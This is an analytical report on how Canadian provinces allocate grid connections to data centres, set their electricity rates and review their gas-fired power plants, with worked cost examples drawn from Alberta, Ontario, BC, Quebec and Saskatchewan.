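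AESO would accept applications for six weeks at a time, roughly every nine months, and the grid studies would take another three to six months. The draft limits tethering to gas-fired plants, although the regulation allows any kind of generation or storage. According to Potkins, AESO wants plants that could keep the data centre running even if both were cut off from the rest of the grid. The Pembina Institute supported the bring-your-own approach in its submission *Bring Your Own Generation* (2026), but objected to the restriction to gas. AESO's engineering concern is reasonable because wind and solar alone cannot supply a steady load, but it is weaker for renewables combined with large batteries or backup gas, which the draft also excludes. AESO says it will review the restriction before each intake.

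The regulation is in force, but by late autumn developers still could not use the main route it created. AESO first planned to publish the final process in late July or early August 2026, then postponed it to later in the fall. On 19 November, AESO's *Phase 2A* page (2026) still showed the process at the consultation stage, with no update since 8 September.

### Alberta's December changes

On 2 December 2026, AESO announced that it would extend similar requirements to data centres that connect to local distribution lines. The regulation had not covered these because they do not draw directly from the transmission system. Under the plan, they too would need new generation equal to their load, and would have to operate for at least a year before requesting a transmission connection. AESO intends to submit the rules to the Alberta Utilities Commission in January 2027 and has not decided how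 to treat projects already under way, according to Calgary Dispatch's *AESO plans new power rules for data centres on Alberta’s local grids* (2026).

Bill 42 received royal assent a day later. It creates a provincial system for approving data centres as well as their connections. The government intends to make the Alberta Utilities Commission the main regulator for data centres of 10 MW or more (Calgary Dispatch, *Alberta passes data centre bill as debate over electricity costs continues*, 2026). It has also promised to keep them at least 600 metres from the nearest home, with some exceptions, and off the best farmland (Government of Alberta, *New restrictions on data centres*, 2026).

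These provisions do not apply until the government proclaims them, and much of the detail will come in later regulations. MacPherson (2026) found in *Alberta's ‘Raise the Bar’ Data Centre Promises Missing from New Bill* that the bill as introduced contained almost none of the specific protections the province had promised. MacPherson also reported that the bill moves approval authority from municipalities to the province. That could change how AESO's zoning requirement works, since a town's refusal would matter less if the province could approve the site anyway. Global News' *Alberta proposes data centre buffer zone near homes* reported 70 proposals in the province in November, so the wording of the regulations will affect many projects.

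### Ontario: the government decides

Alberta ranks projects mainly by whether they bring their own power and are ready to build. Ontario also plans to judge how much they would benefit the province. Its Protect Ontario by Securing Affordable Energy for Generations Act, 2025 (Bill 40) gave the provincial government the final say on which large loads may connect. Before the Act, a developer that met the technical requirements and paid its share of the costs could generally expect a connection.

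On 13 August 2026 the Government of Ontario published a draft *Data Centre Playbook* (2026) describing how it would use this power. The draft proposes two assessments. One, the system impact assessment, would cover whether the grid can supply the data centre, what reinforcements the grid needs and whether the developer will pay for them. It would also consider any plan to generate power on site, though the draft does not require one.

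The strategic priority assessment would judge a project under three headings:

- **Economic development:** jobs, investment, tax revenue, local suppliers and computing power for Ontario's smaller businesses.
- **Data security and digital sovereignty:** the protection of sensitive data and critical systems, with a preference for Canadian owners and operators.
- **Communities and public confidence:** local benefits, local support, and limits on noise, water use and pressure on municipal services.

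It is not clear how heavily this second assessment would count. McCarthy Tétrault's *Ontario Launches Data Centre Playbook* (2026) interprets the draft to mean that the province will approve only projects that satisfy all three headings. But the draft describes the assessments as input into the government's decision, and says the strategic one matters particularly when projects compete for scarce power. It gives no weights or passing score, so the draft does not establish whether a foreign-owned data centre with strong local support would qualify.

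The draft also leaves open which data centres need approval. In September 2025 the government suggested a threshold of 50 MW, but the Playbook leaves the figure to a future regulation. Until the province sets a threshold, a developer planning a 40 MW data centre cannot be sure whether Bill 40 will apply to it. By contrast, the IESO's new technical requirements cover every data centre on the transmission system and those above 10 MW on local lines, according to Slipp and colleagues.

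Public comments on the draft closed on 12 September. The government promised the final Playbook for the fall, along with a strategy for the AI industry. The province has the authority to choose among data centres, but the Bill 40 regulations needed to settle how it will do so were still pending in mid-August.

Federal policy would also influence which projects Ontario favours under its draft plan. One of the plan's digital sovereignty criteria is that projects fit with federal planning, and the province has written to Solomon asking Ottawa to make digital sovereignty a priority.

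### British Columbia and Quebec: rationing hydroelectricity

British Columbia requires data centre developers to compete in a selection process for up to 400 MW of renewable electricity, as Slipp and colleagues describe. The province set aside 300 MW of this for AI and 100 MW for other data centres over two years. Solomon gave the same figure for AI in his February testimony. Mines and other traditional industries do not have to compete, and the province has banned new connections for cryptocurrency mining.

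A competition avoids the main fault of a queue because applying first brings no advantage. It also sets a limit in advance on how much load data centres can add to the province's grid in each round. However, if several good projects apply at once, the province has to reject some that its grid might have been able to serve a few years later. Companies must also plan around the bidding schedule, which may not match when they need the power.

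Quebec has been choosing among large customers for longer. A 2023 law ended Hydro-Québec's duty to serve new customers asking for 5 MW or more, where the previous limit was 50 MW. These customers now need authorisation from the provincial energy minister, who considers whether Hydro-Québec can supply the power and what the project would do for the economy, society and the environment. In November 2023 the minister awarded 956 MW to 11 industrial projects, although companies had asked for many times that amount.

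Quebec's rule covers factories as well as data centres, so an AI company may compete for power with a battery plant or a steelmaker that wants to replace coal with electricity. Quebec can therefore compare different uses of the same power, which Alberta does not do under its data centre rules. The rule also gives one politician wide discretion. Because the threshold is low, even fairly small data centres need political approval, and applicants cannot guarantee themselves priority by meeting a simple test, as they can in Alberta by providing matching generation.

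### Saskatchewan: a rule that may conflict with a monopoly

Saskatchewan published its Data Centre Framework in September 2026, when more than 30 applications were waiting. The law firm Blakes sets out the framework's six principles in its review. The province prefers Canadian owners, experienced operators, local workers and suppliers, and projects that strengthen Canada's control of its data. It plans a single intake for all proposals and requires developers to build or arrange their own power supply.

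The last of these is difficult because SaskPower, the province-owned utility, has the exclusive right to supply electricity in Saskatchewan. A company that wants to generate power on its own site may need SaskPower's consent, and an outside company cannot simply build a plant and sell electricity to the data centre. Blakes notes that the province has not explained how its new rule fits with this monopoly. SaskPower could build a plant for the data centre under a long-term contract, or the province could relax the consent rules. Developers have to bring power but won't know who may legally provide it until the province decides.

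The framework also sets no minimum for local jobs and does not define Canadian ownership, which could refer to the owner of the building or to the company using the computers. Municipalities seem to keep their planning powers. The framework sets out fairly clearly what the province wants, but does not yet give developers a procedure to follow.

### A 100 MW data centre in five provinces

The table shows what a company would face in each province in December 2026 if it wanted to build a 100 MW data centre and buy all its power from the grid. It assumes the company already has land, money and customers. The Ontario entry follows the August draft, and the Saskatchewan entry follows the September framework.

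| Province | Who decides | Main criteria | What could stop the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alberta | AESO, under provincial regulation | Matching generation, readiness, reliability | No tethered power plant, so it ranks behind projects that have one |
| Ontario | The provincial government, with technical advice from the IESO | Grid capacity, full payment of costs, benefits to the province | Weak local benefits or support, or a better use for the power |
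| British Columbia | BC Hydro, in a competition set by the province | How it compares with other bids | Losing the competition, or exceeding any limit on a single project |
| Quebec | The energy minister, with technical advice from Hydro-Québec | Available power and economic, social and environmental effects | The minister prefers another use for the power |
| Saskatchewan | The provincial government and SaskPower | Own power supply, Canadian ownership, local benefits | No supply of its own, or no consent to arrange one |

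The company's chances look worst in Saskatchewan, where its plan breaks an explicit rule. Alberta would let it apply without generation, but AESO has already allocated the first 1,200 MW, and projects with power plants will get priority for any later capacity. The company's best option there would be to sign an agreement with a generating company that is building a gas plant or has an underused one, so that it could become tethered without owning a plant. It would also have to wait for AESO to open the first intake and pay a refundable deposit of $1.5 million.

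A developer could also try to avoid the Alberta rules by shrinking its data centre to 74 MW. That might work for a data centre that really is that small, but not for two neighbouring halves of a larger one, because AESO can count them together. Moving to the local distribution grid may not help for much longer if the commission approves the rules AESO plans to file in January.

In Ontario, the company should expect to need approval, because 100 MW is twice the threshold the government suggested in 2025. Not having its own power plant would hurt its chances less than in Alberta, and it would have a reasonable case if it were Canadian-owned and the host town supported it. In British Columbia, it would be requesting a quarter of the 400 MW, or a third of the AI share, and would need a very strong bid. In Quebec, its request would be 20 times the size that requires the minister's approval. Being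 ready to build would help, but the minister could still decide that a factory would create more jobs with the same electricity.

No federal body appears in the table, so Solomon's account of who allocates the megawatts is accurate in all five provinces.

### What provincial control does well and badly

Provincial control suits Canada because the provinces' electricity systems differ so much that a single national rule would probably fit at least one of them badly. Alberta has plenty of natural gas and can ask private companies to build plants. British Columbia and Quebec depend mostly on hydroelectric dams, which take many years to build, so they have a more urgent need to decide who gets the existing power.

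Provinces can also correct their mistakes quickly. In 18 months Alberta went from a simple cap to a regulation, then planned to close the gap left for local connections. Other provinces can learn from this, and Slipp and colleagues expect Alberta's regulation to serve as a model. But because the rules change so quickly, a developer who planned a project in early 2025 has already had to deal with several sets of them, and some of the current ones are still drafts.

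Competition between provinces is harder to judge. Alberta offers a "concierge" service to guide developers through approvals, and Ontario proposes "white glove service" for projects it favours. But so far provinces have mostly added conditions as more companies applied, rather than easing access to attract investment. They can be demanding while requests exceed the available power. If demand slowed, a province with spare electricity might well relax its rules, and there is no national minimum to prevent it.

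The rules may also just move projects from one province to another. Ontario and Saskatchewan give priority to Canadian owners, but Alberta's connection rules don't. A foreign company that does badly in Ontario could go to Alberta, so Ontario's preference might do little to increase Canadian control of data centres nationally. Similarly, a company that loses British Columbia's competition for renewable power could build in Alberta with a gas plant, and neither province would count the resulting increase in Canada's emissions in its connection process.

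The law firm Lawson Lundell puts Alberta's share of Canada's planned data centre capacity at more than 90%. Many of those projects will never open, but even a small fraction of their capacity would exceed British Columbia's entire 400 MW. A decision by AESO about which power plants qualify could therefore affect the industry's national emissions more than the other four provinces' rules combined.

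Provinces also affect their neighbours through shared power lines. Saskatchewan wants data centres to bring their own power partly to keep electricity available for export to other provinces. A neighbour that relied on those exports would have no say if Saskatchewan changed this policy. Some coordination exists on technical reliability, much of it continental. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation, which sets standards for the interconnected grids of Canada and the United States, created a task force on data centres and other large loads in August 2024. The task force works on keeping the grid stable and does not decide which province should host a data centre.

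Planning is probably the weakest point. A company can apply in Alberta, Ontario and Quebec while intending to build only once, and each operator would count the full load in its queue. Provinces could then build power plants and lines for demand that ends up elsewhere, or dismiss real demand as speculation. They could reduce this risk by sharing lists of applicants and asking each company to disclose its other applications. Ottawa could help organise this without a national regulator or any change in who approves connections.

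## Who sets the price and who pays

The provinces control the price of a data centre's power as well as its connection to the grid. Provincial regulators approve the price, except that in Alberta a competitive market sets the price of the energy itself. Other ratepayers cover any part of the cost of serving a data centre that the data centre does not pay.

### From a utility's costs to a customer's bill

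A utility first forecasts its costs for the year, including fuel, wages, purchased power, interest on debt, and depreciation of plants and lines. These costs plus an allowed profit make up what regulators call the revenue requirement. The regulator reviews the forecast and can refuse costs it considers excessive. It then divides the approved total among classes of customer, mainly according to how much electricity each class uses and how much of that falls at the peak, and sets prices for each class. Households pay mostly by the kilowatt-hour. Large customers also pay for each kilowatt of their highest demand, because the utility has to build for that peak even if they reach it for only an hour.

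Regulators do not always approve the rates utilities request. Hydro-Québec sought increases of 3% for households and 4.8% for businesses in April 2026, but Quebec's regulator, the Régie de l'énergie, refused its initial proposal before ruling on the case in March, according to the Ville de Saguenay, a Quebec city that distributes its own power.

Quebec law lets some customer classes pay more than they cost to serve so that others can pay less, which is called cross-subsidy. Hydro-Québec acknowledges wide gaps between classes in its written answers to the Régie, *Réponses du Distributeur à la demande de renseignements no 1* (2026). In CFIB's *5 correctifs urgents pour stopper la dérive réglementaire*, business groups complain that electricity bills can now include the cost of fast charging stations and of aid to Montreal's light rail network, and they call for a public debate on cross-subsidy.

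### How one large customer changes everyone's bill

In this invented example, a utility spends $80 million a year to supply 1,000 million kilowatt-hours (kWh), so its customers pay an average of 8 cents per kWh. A data centre then asks for 250 million kWh a year.

| Situation | Utility's yearly cost | Data centre pays | Everyone else pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | $80 million | Nothing | 8.0¢ per kWh |
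| The grid has spare capacity, and all customers pay the same price | $85 million | $17 million | 6.8¢ per kWh |
| The utility must build, and all customers pay the same price | $110 million | $22 million | 8.8¢ per kWh |
| The utility must build, and the data centre pays 12¢ | $110 million | $30 million | 8.0¢ per kWh |
| The utility builds, and the data centre closes | $110 million | Nothing | 11.0¢ per kWh |

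If the utility has spare capacity, the data centre adds $5 million in costs but helps pay for plants and lines that the utility already owns, so everyone's price falls by 15%. If the utility has to build new plants and lines at 12 cents per kWh, the data centre adds $30 million in costs but pays only $22 million, and other customers pay the remaining $8 million. A special rate of 12 cents covers that $8 million, but only while the data centre stays open.

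The Canadian Climate Institute argues that data centres could lower average rates by spreading the system's costs over more sales, but only if they locate where the grid has room, such as old industrial sites, and use less power for short periods when demand peaks. If supply fails to keep up with their demand, the institute expects prices to rise, which would also discourage people from buying heat pumps and electric cars. The argument is sound, but it depends on spare capacity, and provinces have begun rationing connections because they are running short of it.

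### Quebec's proposed rate

In Quebec, new power costs more than old. The province's older dams supply 165 billion kWh a year, the "heritage" block, which was priced at about 3 cents per kWh in 2021. Newer supplies cost about 11 cents, according to Cain (2026), in *Mémoire de 9380-8566 Québec inc. et Google Cloud Canada Corporation*, an expert report for Google. Existing customers pay rates that blend the two, so each large new customer raises the average cost.

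In February 2026 Hydro-Québec asked the Régie to create a separate rate, averaging about 13 cents per kWh, for data centres authorised to draw 5 MW or more. It also asked to charge cryptocurrency miners 19.5 cents. Large industrial customers pay an average of 6.82 cents. Hydro-Québec's *A new rate for data centres and a rate adjustment for blockchains* (2026) reports that data centres drew about 200 MW at their peak and could draw about 1,000 MW by 2035.

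Hydro-Québec derived the 13 cents from the marginal cost of supplying one more customer. Its *Nouveau tarif CD applicable aux centres de données* (2026) puts this cost at 12 cents per kWh for energy, plus $166 a year for each kilowatt of capacity. For a data centre running at 95% of its maximum, capacity adds about 2 cents per kWh. The total is about 14 cents, so by its own estimate the utility would recover slightly less than the cost of new supply.

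The rate also has terms meant to stop developers from reserving power they never use. Each data centre would commit to a ten-year schedule for increasing its demand. If it used less than 60% of the scheduled amount, it would pay $92.28 for each kilowatt below that level. A company that committed to 100 MW and reached only 40 MW would therefore pay for 20 MW, or about $1.8 million each time the charge applied. A data centre that went more than 10% over its schedule would pay double the energy price during those hours.

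### The hearing at the Régie

The Régie began hearing the case on 1 October 2026. Hydro-Québec says it only wants to keep households from paying for the data centre industry's growth, without slowing the industry. It had hired the consulting firm Dunsky to study other North American markets. Alexis Renaud-Bezot, a Dunsky analyst, testified that other jurisdictions had raised data centre rates for the same reason (MTL Blog's *Consultants for Hydro-Québec defend proposal to double energy costs for data centres* (2026)). He also said that developers now care more about getting power than about its price, and that they keep building in New England although electricity there is expensive. He argued that Quebec would still compete well with Ontario, New Brunswick and Nova Scotia at 13 cents (Noovo Info's *La hausse des tarifs d'électricité ne devrait pas dissuader les centres* (2026)).

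This testimony is some evidence against the fear that data centres would go elsewhere, but it is little help in judging whether 13 cents is fair. If developers will pay almost anything for a quick connection, the same evidence would also support a price of 20 cents.

Google, which announced plans in 2021 for a $735 million data centre in Beauharnois, near Montreal, wants the Régie to reject the rate. Cain accepts that new supply costs more than old in Quebec, and that this can shift costs to other customers. But he argues that new wind farms and dams serve the whole grid, so data centres should not pay the full cost alone. He also says that steady, predictable demand makes a grid cheaper to run, and that data centres account for only about 16% of the growth in demand that Hydro-Québec expects by 2032.

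The 16% figure is out of date because it comes from a Hydro-Québec forecast published in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released. The utility now tells the Régie that growth from data centres is far out of proportion to growth from other customers. Still, Cain's main point does not depend on the exact share. Hydro-Québec confirmed to the Régie that any increase in demand, from any kind of customer, can require new investment. A battery factory that used the same amount of power at the same hours would add much the same cost, yet it would pay the ordinary rate.

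The Régie's staff also asked Hydro-Québec to reconcile its new proposal with its position in a 2018 case about cryptocurrency miners, when it said it would be unfair to assign certain customers a larger share of expensive new power. The company replied that it still divides its costs evenly among customers, and that choosing rates is a separate exercise. The answer is consistent, but it confirms that data centres would pay well above their share of average costs. Hydro-Québec expects them to contribute substantially to subsidizing other customers.

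Google has a stronger case on existing data centres. Their operators signed up under the old rate, and the province had already approved their power. Hydro-Québec offers to phase in the new rate for them, starting at 62% and reaching the full rate in April 2030. Cain would leave them on the old rate until the Régie reviews the costs of all large customers together.

On 26 October Justice Élif Oral of the Quebec Superior Court struck down two decrees that the Quebec government had issued early in the year, one of which supported the proposal by saying that data centres' rates should reflect the cost of new supply. She ruled that the government may tell the Régie about its concerns but may not impose an outcome. She rejected the companies' claim that the government had acted in bad faith, and Hydro-Québec kept its request unchanged, according to MTL Blog's *Hydro-Québec maintains plan to boost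 rates for data centres despite court ruling* (2026). The Régie can still adopt the 13-cent rate, but it now has to justify it with the evidence.

The opponents testified on 7 December. Gabriel Angeli, founder of the data centre company First Block, said no Quebec cloud company could afford the increase. Brady Yauch, an energy consultant for five of the companies opposing it, proposed that data centres cut their use at peak times instead, so the province would not have to expand the grid for a few weeks of extreme weather. Hydro-Québec's lawyers got him to agree that an aluminium smelter employs far more people than a data centre (Reynolds (2026), in *Hausse des tarifs d'Hydro-Québec*).

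Yauch's idea would reduce the need for new capacity, which accounts for about 2 of the 14 cents in Hydro-Québec's estimate. It would reduce the other 12 cents much less, because a data centre that stops for a few cold weeks still needs energy for the rest of the year.

The Régie has not yet decided on the higher rate and has scheduled hearings until 18 December. Hydro-Québec had asked for the rate to start on 1 November 2026, a date that has already passed. The rate is still a proposal, although some accounts, including the Canadian Climate Institute's, describe Quebec as already charging it.

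### A year's bill for a 100 MW data centre

A 100 MW data centre running at 90% of its maximum for a year uses 788.4 million kWh (100,000 kW × 8,760 hours × 0.9). At 13 cents per kWh, its bill would be about C$102.5 million.

| Basis | Average price | Yearly total |
|---|---|---|
| Existing large-power average in Quebec | 6.82¢ | $53.8 million |
| Proposed rate, using the 13¢ average | 13¢ | $102.5 million |
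| Proposed rate, adding up its two charges | 13.7¢ | $107.9 million |
| Hydro-Québec's estimate of what new supply costs | 14.1¢ | $111.2 million |

The proposed average would add about $48.7 million a year, an increase of 91%. The third row uses the charges in Hydro-Québec's *Texte proposé pour le nouveau tarif visant les centres de données* (2026), which are 8.71 cents per kWh and $32.704 a month for each kilowatt of peak demand. Its total is based on the data centre reaching 100 MW at least once a month. A credit for customers who take power at high voltage would lower this total somewhat.

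A data centre that leaves many of its computers idle pays more per kWh because the demand charge depends on its peak power use. An existing data centre of the same size would pay about $63.5 million a year at the first stage of the transition, 18% more than it pays now.

At the existing rate, this customer would pay less than half of what Hydro-Québec expects its power to cost. The shortfall would be about $57 million a year. This estimate depends on the utility's forecast of future costs, so the 12 cents it forecasts is the most important number for the Régie to assess in the case.

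### Ontario's "Class C"

Ontario proposes to put new data centres above 1 MW in a separate class that pays a higher rate than other industrial customers. The province's draft Playbook also says data centres should pay the full cost of their electricity and of the plants and lines built for them. McCarthy Tétrault notes that most other jurisdictions set a higher threshold for such a class.

Much of the effect would come through the Global Adjustment, an Ontario electricity charge. Through contracts or regulation, Ontario has guaranteed many generators a price that is often higher than the wholesale market price. The Global Adjustment covers the difference and the cost of conservation programs. Households and most businesses pay it on every kWh. Under the Industrial Conservation Initiative, many large customers, known as Class A, instead pay a share based on how much power they use in the province's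 five highest-demand hours of the year. A factory that shuts down in those hours can avoid most of the charge.

New data centres in the special class could not join the initiative, although existing Class A data centres could stay. Ontario has not published a price for the class, so nobody can yet calculate the cost of exclusion. As an invented example, suppose the Global Adjustment totals $5 billion a year and Ontario's demand in the five hours averages 20,000 MW. A 100 MW data centre in the initiative would pay $25 million a year if it ran normally in those hours, and $5 million if it cut back to 20 MW. Outside the initiative, at an assumed 4 cents per kWh on 788.4 million kWh a year, it would pay $31.5 million, which is $6.5 million to $26.5 million more.

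Ontario has a reasonable motive for excluding them. The Global Adjustment has to raise the same total whatever any one customer does, so when a data centre avoids $20 million by switching to its backup generators for five hours, other customers pay it. But exclusion would remove a strong reason to use less power when the grid is most strained, which Yauch and the Canadian Climate Institute want to encourage. Ontario could solve this by offering the new class a smaller discount for cutting demand, based on what the cut saves the grid.

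### Alberta's levy

Alberta charges a 2% levy on the computer hardware in grid-connected data centres that draw 75 MW or more, and companies can deduct the full amount from their Alberta corporate income tax once the data centre is profitable, according to the law firm MLT Aikins.

A company therefore owes a levy of $20 million for each $1 billion of hardware. If it has $1 billion of hardware and makes no profit that year, it pays the $20 million. If it owes $30 million in Alberta income tax, it subtracts the levy from that bill, so it pays $20 million in levy and $10 million in income tax, for the same total of $30 million. The levy works much like a minimum tax, guaranteeing the province some revenue from data centres in their early years, when equipment costs may eliminate their taxable profit, without adding to the total tax paid by very profitable ones.

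Hydro-Québec lists the levy among measures other places have taken to manage data centres' demand for power. The levy fits that description only loosely, because it depends on the value of the computers rather than on how much electricity they use or when. It is also a tax, so the money does not automatically reduce anyone's power bill.

Ratepayers in Alberta face a different risk from those in Quebec. In Alberta's competitive market, the most expensive power plant needed in a given hour sets the price for everyone buying at the market price. A large new load can bring a more expensive plant into use and raise that price, even if the data centre pays its own bills in full. The levy does not limit this increase, but the province's preference for data centres that come with matching generation might, as long as the new plants open on time.

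### Have data centres raised bills in Canada?

In 2025, only 20 of Hydro-Québec's data centre contracts were large enough for the proposed rate. They used 1.27 billion kWh, less than 1% of the 165 billion kWh that the province's heritage dams alone supply. Charging them the full new rate would bring in about $78 million more a year. If that money were spread over the whole heritage supply, a household using 11,000 kWh a year would save about $5 a year.

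The concern is growth. If data centres in Quebec add another 800 MW by 2035, run almost constantly, and pay the existing average rate for power that costs 12 cents a kilowatt-hour, the shortfall would be roughly $345 million a year, or about $23 for the same household. The many Quebec homes that heat with electricity would pay more. These rough estimates suggest a noticeable cost, but not a crisis.

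Most of the effect on prices in Alberta is also still to come. The projects that shared the province's first 1,200 MW were seeking service in 2027 and 2028, so their effect can't be judged from bills to date.

Hydro-Québec relies on American evidence to show what could go wrong, but its filing overstates a Bloomberg finding. The filing says that bills rose by as much as 267% in five years in places where data centres were growing fast. Bloomberg's figure was for wholesale prices near data centres, and wholesale prices make up only part of a household's bill. The 267% was also the largest increase rather than a typical one.

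American results also do not apply easily to most of Canada. In several US regions, utilities buy power in competitive markets, where a shortage raises the price of all of it, including power from old plants whose running costs have not risen. In Quebec, power from the old dams stays at its low regulated price, and only the new supply is expensive. The American results are most relevant to Alberta, which has a competitive market.

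### Can data centres "pay their own way"?

Governments and technology companies now routinely promise, as in the federal principles, that data centres will cover their own costs. This can mean either that a data centre pays the same average rate as any other large customer or that it pays the cost of the new supply it makes necessary. In Quebec the second is about twice the first, so a company paying the average rate can say it covers its own costs while other customers pay about half the cost of its power.

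The case for a special rate is strongest where that gap is wide and data centres account for much of the growth. The gap is already wide in Quebec, and on Hydro-Québec's forecasts, data centres are likely to account for much of the growth there. Cheap power from old dams is also limited, and Quebecers could reasonably prefer to keep its benefits for themselves. Requiring the energy minister's approval for large projects does not solve the problem, because approved projects would still pay the old rate.

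The main objection to it concerns fairness between customers. Utility regulators traditionally allow rates to differ when customers cost different amounts to serve, but not because they are in different lines of business. Manitoba's Bill 39, which has received royal assent but still needs proclamation, partly avoids this objection. It doubles the energy and demand prices for data centres and cryptocurrency miners, and also, by default, for any new project of 5 MW or more. Quebec could similarly charge every large new customer the marginal rate, then openly subsidise the factories it wants to attract. Governments seldom do this, perhaps because it would show the public what each subsidy costs.

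On balance, the argument for charging new data centres about 13 cents is convincing if the Régie accepts Hydro-Québec's cost estimates. It is weaker for existing data centres, because the system already meets their demand and needs no new dam or wind farm for them unless that demand grows.

No rate fully protects other customers if a data centre closes. Under Hydro-Québec's proposal, a 100 MW data centre that shut down but kept its contract would owe a minimum demand charge of about $2.5 million a month for at most a year, plus the charges for falling short of its schedule. But a wind farm built to supply it would take decades to pay off. Quebec could probably sell the power to another of the many companies waiting for a connection, but a province with fewer applicants would need longer contracts or a large deposit before building.

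## When a data centre builds its own power plant

Alberta gives priority to data centres that come with matching generation, and Saskatchewan requires developers to arrange their own supply. The new plant usually burns natural gas. Gas turbines can run day and night and take less time to build than a dam or a nuclear reactor, and Alberta has plenty of gas. AESO's draft process would accept only gas-fired plants at first. Alberta also wants to sell more gas, and in December 2024 its innovation minister, Nate Glubish, said data centres would play a "significant role" in a plan to double oil and gas production, according to Corporate Knights' *The Wonder Valley data centre in Alberta would erase two decades*.

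Federal environmental law has little bearing on a data centre that buys hydroelectricity from the grid. But a gas plant emits carbon dioxide, often needs river water, and can disturb fish and migratory birds, and Parliament can make laws about all of these. Three federal measures could apply to such a plant: the Impact Assessment Act, the Clean Electricity Regulations and the carbon pricing law. Since late 2025, the federal government has pulled back on all three, at least in Alberta.

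### How federal review of gas plants ended

Until September 2026, a company planning a fossil-fuelled power plant of 200 MW or more had to submit it to the federal Impact Assessment Agency of Canada. Pembina Institute's *Assessing Fossil Fuel-fired Electricity* describes that threshold. The federal cabinet has since removed these plants from the Project List, the regulation that names the kinds of project the agency reviews, so no fossil-fuelled plant now gets an automatic federal review, whatever its size. The change took effect on 3 September, according to Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Physical Activities Regulations* (2026).

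For projects still on the list, a review has up to five stages. It starts with planning, when the company files a description of the project and the agency asks the public, Indigenous peoples and other governments for comments. The agency sends the company a summary of the issues they raise, then decides whether the project needs a full assessment. It has 180 days for this stage but can issue an "early decision". If it orders a full assessment, the company writes a detailed study of the project's effects, the agency or an independent panel evaluates it, and the minister or cabinet decides whether the project may go ahead and on what conditions. Officials then check that the company meets the conditions.

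Gas plants made up a fifth of the project descriptions the agency received under the Act. Each time, the agency decided that a full assessment was unnecessary, so no gas plant got past the planning stage. Ottawa gave this record as a reason for removing gas plants from the list.

Its other reason was to make the list match the Act, which Parliament amended in 2024 after the Supreme Court's ruling. Under the amended Act, greenhouse gas emissions no longer count as a federal effect for certain projects. The agency therefore had little scope to weigh a gas plant's main environmental harm.

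### Two early decisions

Mihta Askiy is a planned data centre with its own 650 MW gas plant, about 40 kilometres northeast of Peace River in northern Alberta. The Woodland Cree First Nation holds 51% of the project and a Calgary company, Sovereign Digital Infrastructure, holds the rest, according to Connect CRE's *Alberta, Feds Waive Further Impact Assessments on Mihta Askiy Data Centre Project*. The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada took comments for three weeks in January 2026 and decided on 4 March that the project needed no further assessment. The review took 64 of the 180 days allowed, according to the agency's *Mihta Askiy Data Center Project* (2026).

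The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada concluded that the plant's harmful effects within federal jurisdiction would be limited, or that existing laws would deal with them. Its *Government of Canada provides early decision on Mihta Askiy Data Center Project* (2026) lists three federal laws, which protect migratory birds, fish and species at risk. It also lists five Alberta laws, which cover environmental protection, power plants, historic sites, water and public land. The developer still needs any permits these laws require.

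Greenlight, which will supply Meta's data centre, is much larger. Its gas plant would produce up to 1,864 MW, more than nine times the old threshold, yet the review took only 52 days, according to the Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Government of Canada Provides Early Decision on Greenlight Electricity Centre Project* (2025). The agency decided on 2 October 2025 and gave much the same reasons. This time it named only the federal migratory birds law and Alberta's laws on water and historic sites, but said the list was incomplete.

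The Impact Assessment Agency of Canada's *Notice of Early Decision with Reasons* (2025) lists the factors the agency had to consider for Greenlight, including effects within federal jurisdiction, effects on Indigenous rights, public comments, and whether a government could deal with the federal effects by means other than an impact assessment. That last factor lets the agency rely on provincial laws when it ends a federal review. None of the factors concerns how much electricity a data centre should use or whether Alberta's grid can supply it.

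### Wonder Valley

Wonder Valley is a $70 billion data centre complex that the investor and television personality Kevin O'Leary wants to build south of Grande Prairie, Alberta. The original plan calls for 7.5 GW of gas-fired power, more than half of Alberta's peak demand. *O’Leary Data Centre Megaproject Faces Two New Applications for Judicial Reviews* (MacPherson, 2026) puts the planned capacity at 9 GW.

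The province exempted the project from a provincial environmental impact assessment because the project was not on the list of activities that must have one. A provincial official advised O'Leary's company to ask the federal agency about a federal review, but The Deep Dive's *Alberta Exempts Kevin O’Leary’s Wonder Valley Data Centre from Environmental Review* found no confirmed federal decision at that time. The rules then in force required a gas plant of that size to enter the federal process. The developers do not seem to have started that process before the rules changed, and their gas plant no longer requires it.

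Jason Wang, an analyst at the Pembina Institute, estimated the project's emissions for The Energy Mix, a Canadian climate news site, and Corporate Knights republished the results. At the full 7.5 GW, the project would emit between 25.7 and 30.5 million tonnes of greenhouse gases a year, depending on the turbines and the source of the gas. That would add about 4% to Canada's annual emissions of about 700 million tonnes and roughly cancel the 27 million tonnes that Alberta cut by phasing out most of its coal power between 2005 and 2023.

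Wang also estimated emissions from the first phase alone, which would need 1,400 MW. A combined-cycle plant, the most efficient kind of gas plant, would emit about 4.7 million tonnes a year burning shale gas, or 1.3 million with carbon capture at about 80% efficiency. The developers have promised carbon capture, but not necessarily from the start, and it would require building a pipeline to carry the carbon dioxide to a storage site.

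These estimates appear to assume that the plants run at full power almost all year. At the first phase's rate of emissions, 7.5 GW running constantly would produce about 25 million tonnes a year, close to the bottom of Wang's range. The article says the range also depends on whether the project includes carbon capture, but 80% capture across the whole site would cut emissions to about 7 million tonnes, far below the range. The published range is therefore best read as an estimate for a fully built site that runs constantly and captures little or no carbon, and many projects of this size are never fully built.

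Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation, whose members hunt and trap in the area, has brought three court challenges, according to *Kevin O'Leary-backed data centre campus facing 3 judicial reviews by First Nation* (Weisberg, 2026). The first, over a water licence, was due to be heard in December 2026. In September the First Nation challenged the provincial exemption as "irrational" and unfair. In October it challenged Alberta's decision to consult it at the lowest level, which gave it 15 working days to respond to the project plans. All three cases concern provincial decisions, so a win would not by itself lead to a federal review.

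### Do other laws cover the effects?

Environmental groups had opposed removing gas plants from the Project List since Ottawa proposed it in 2024. Environmental Defence (2024) asked for a federal assessment of every high-carbon project and for greenhouse gases to count again as a federal effect. The Pembina Institute wanted the agency to keep reviewing these plants and to examine closely how their owners planned to reduce emissions.

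David Wright, a law professor at the University of Calgary, made a broader complaint about the provincial exemptions. According to Connect CRE, he told CBC that governments were retreating from environmental assessment just as a very resource-intensive industry arrived, and were "kind of going on faith that all is going to go well". Ryan Fournier, a spokesman for Alberta's environment ministry, replied that no data centre had bypassed an assessment. He said the law determines which projects need one, and that the others must still get permits and submit technical studies of their effects on air, land and water.

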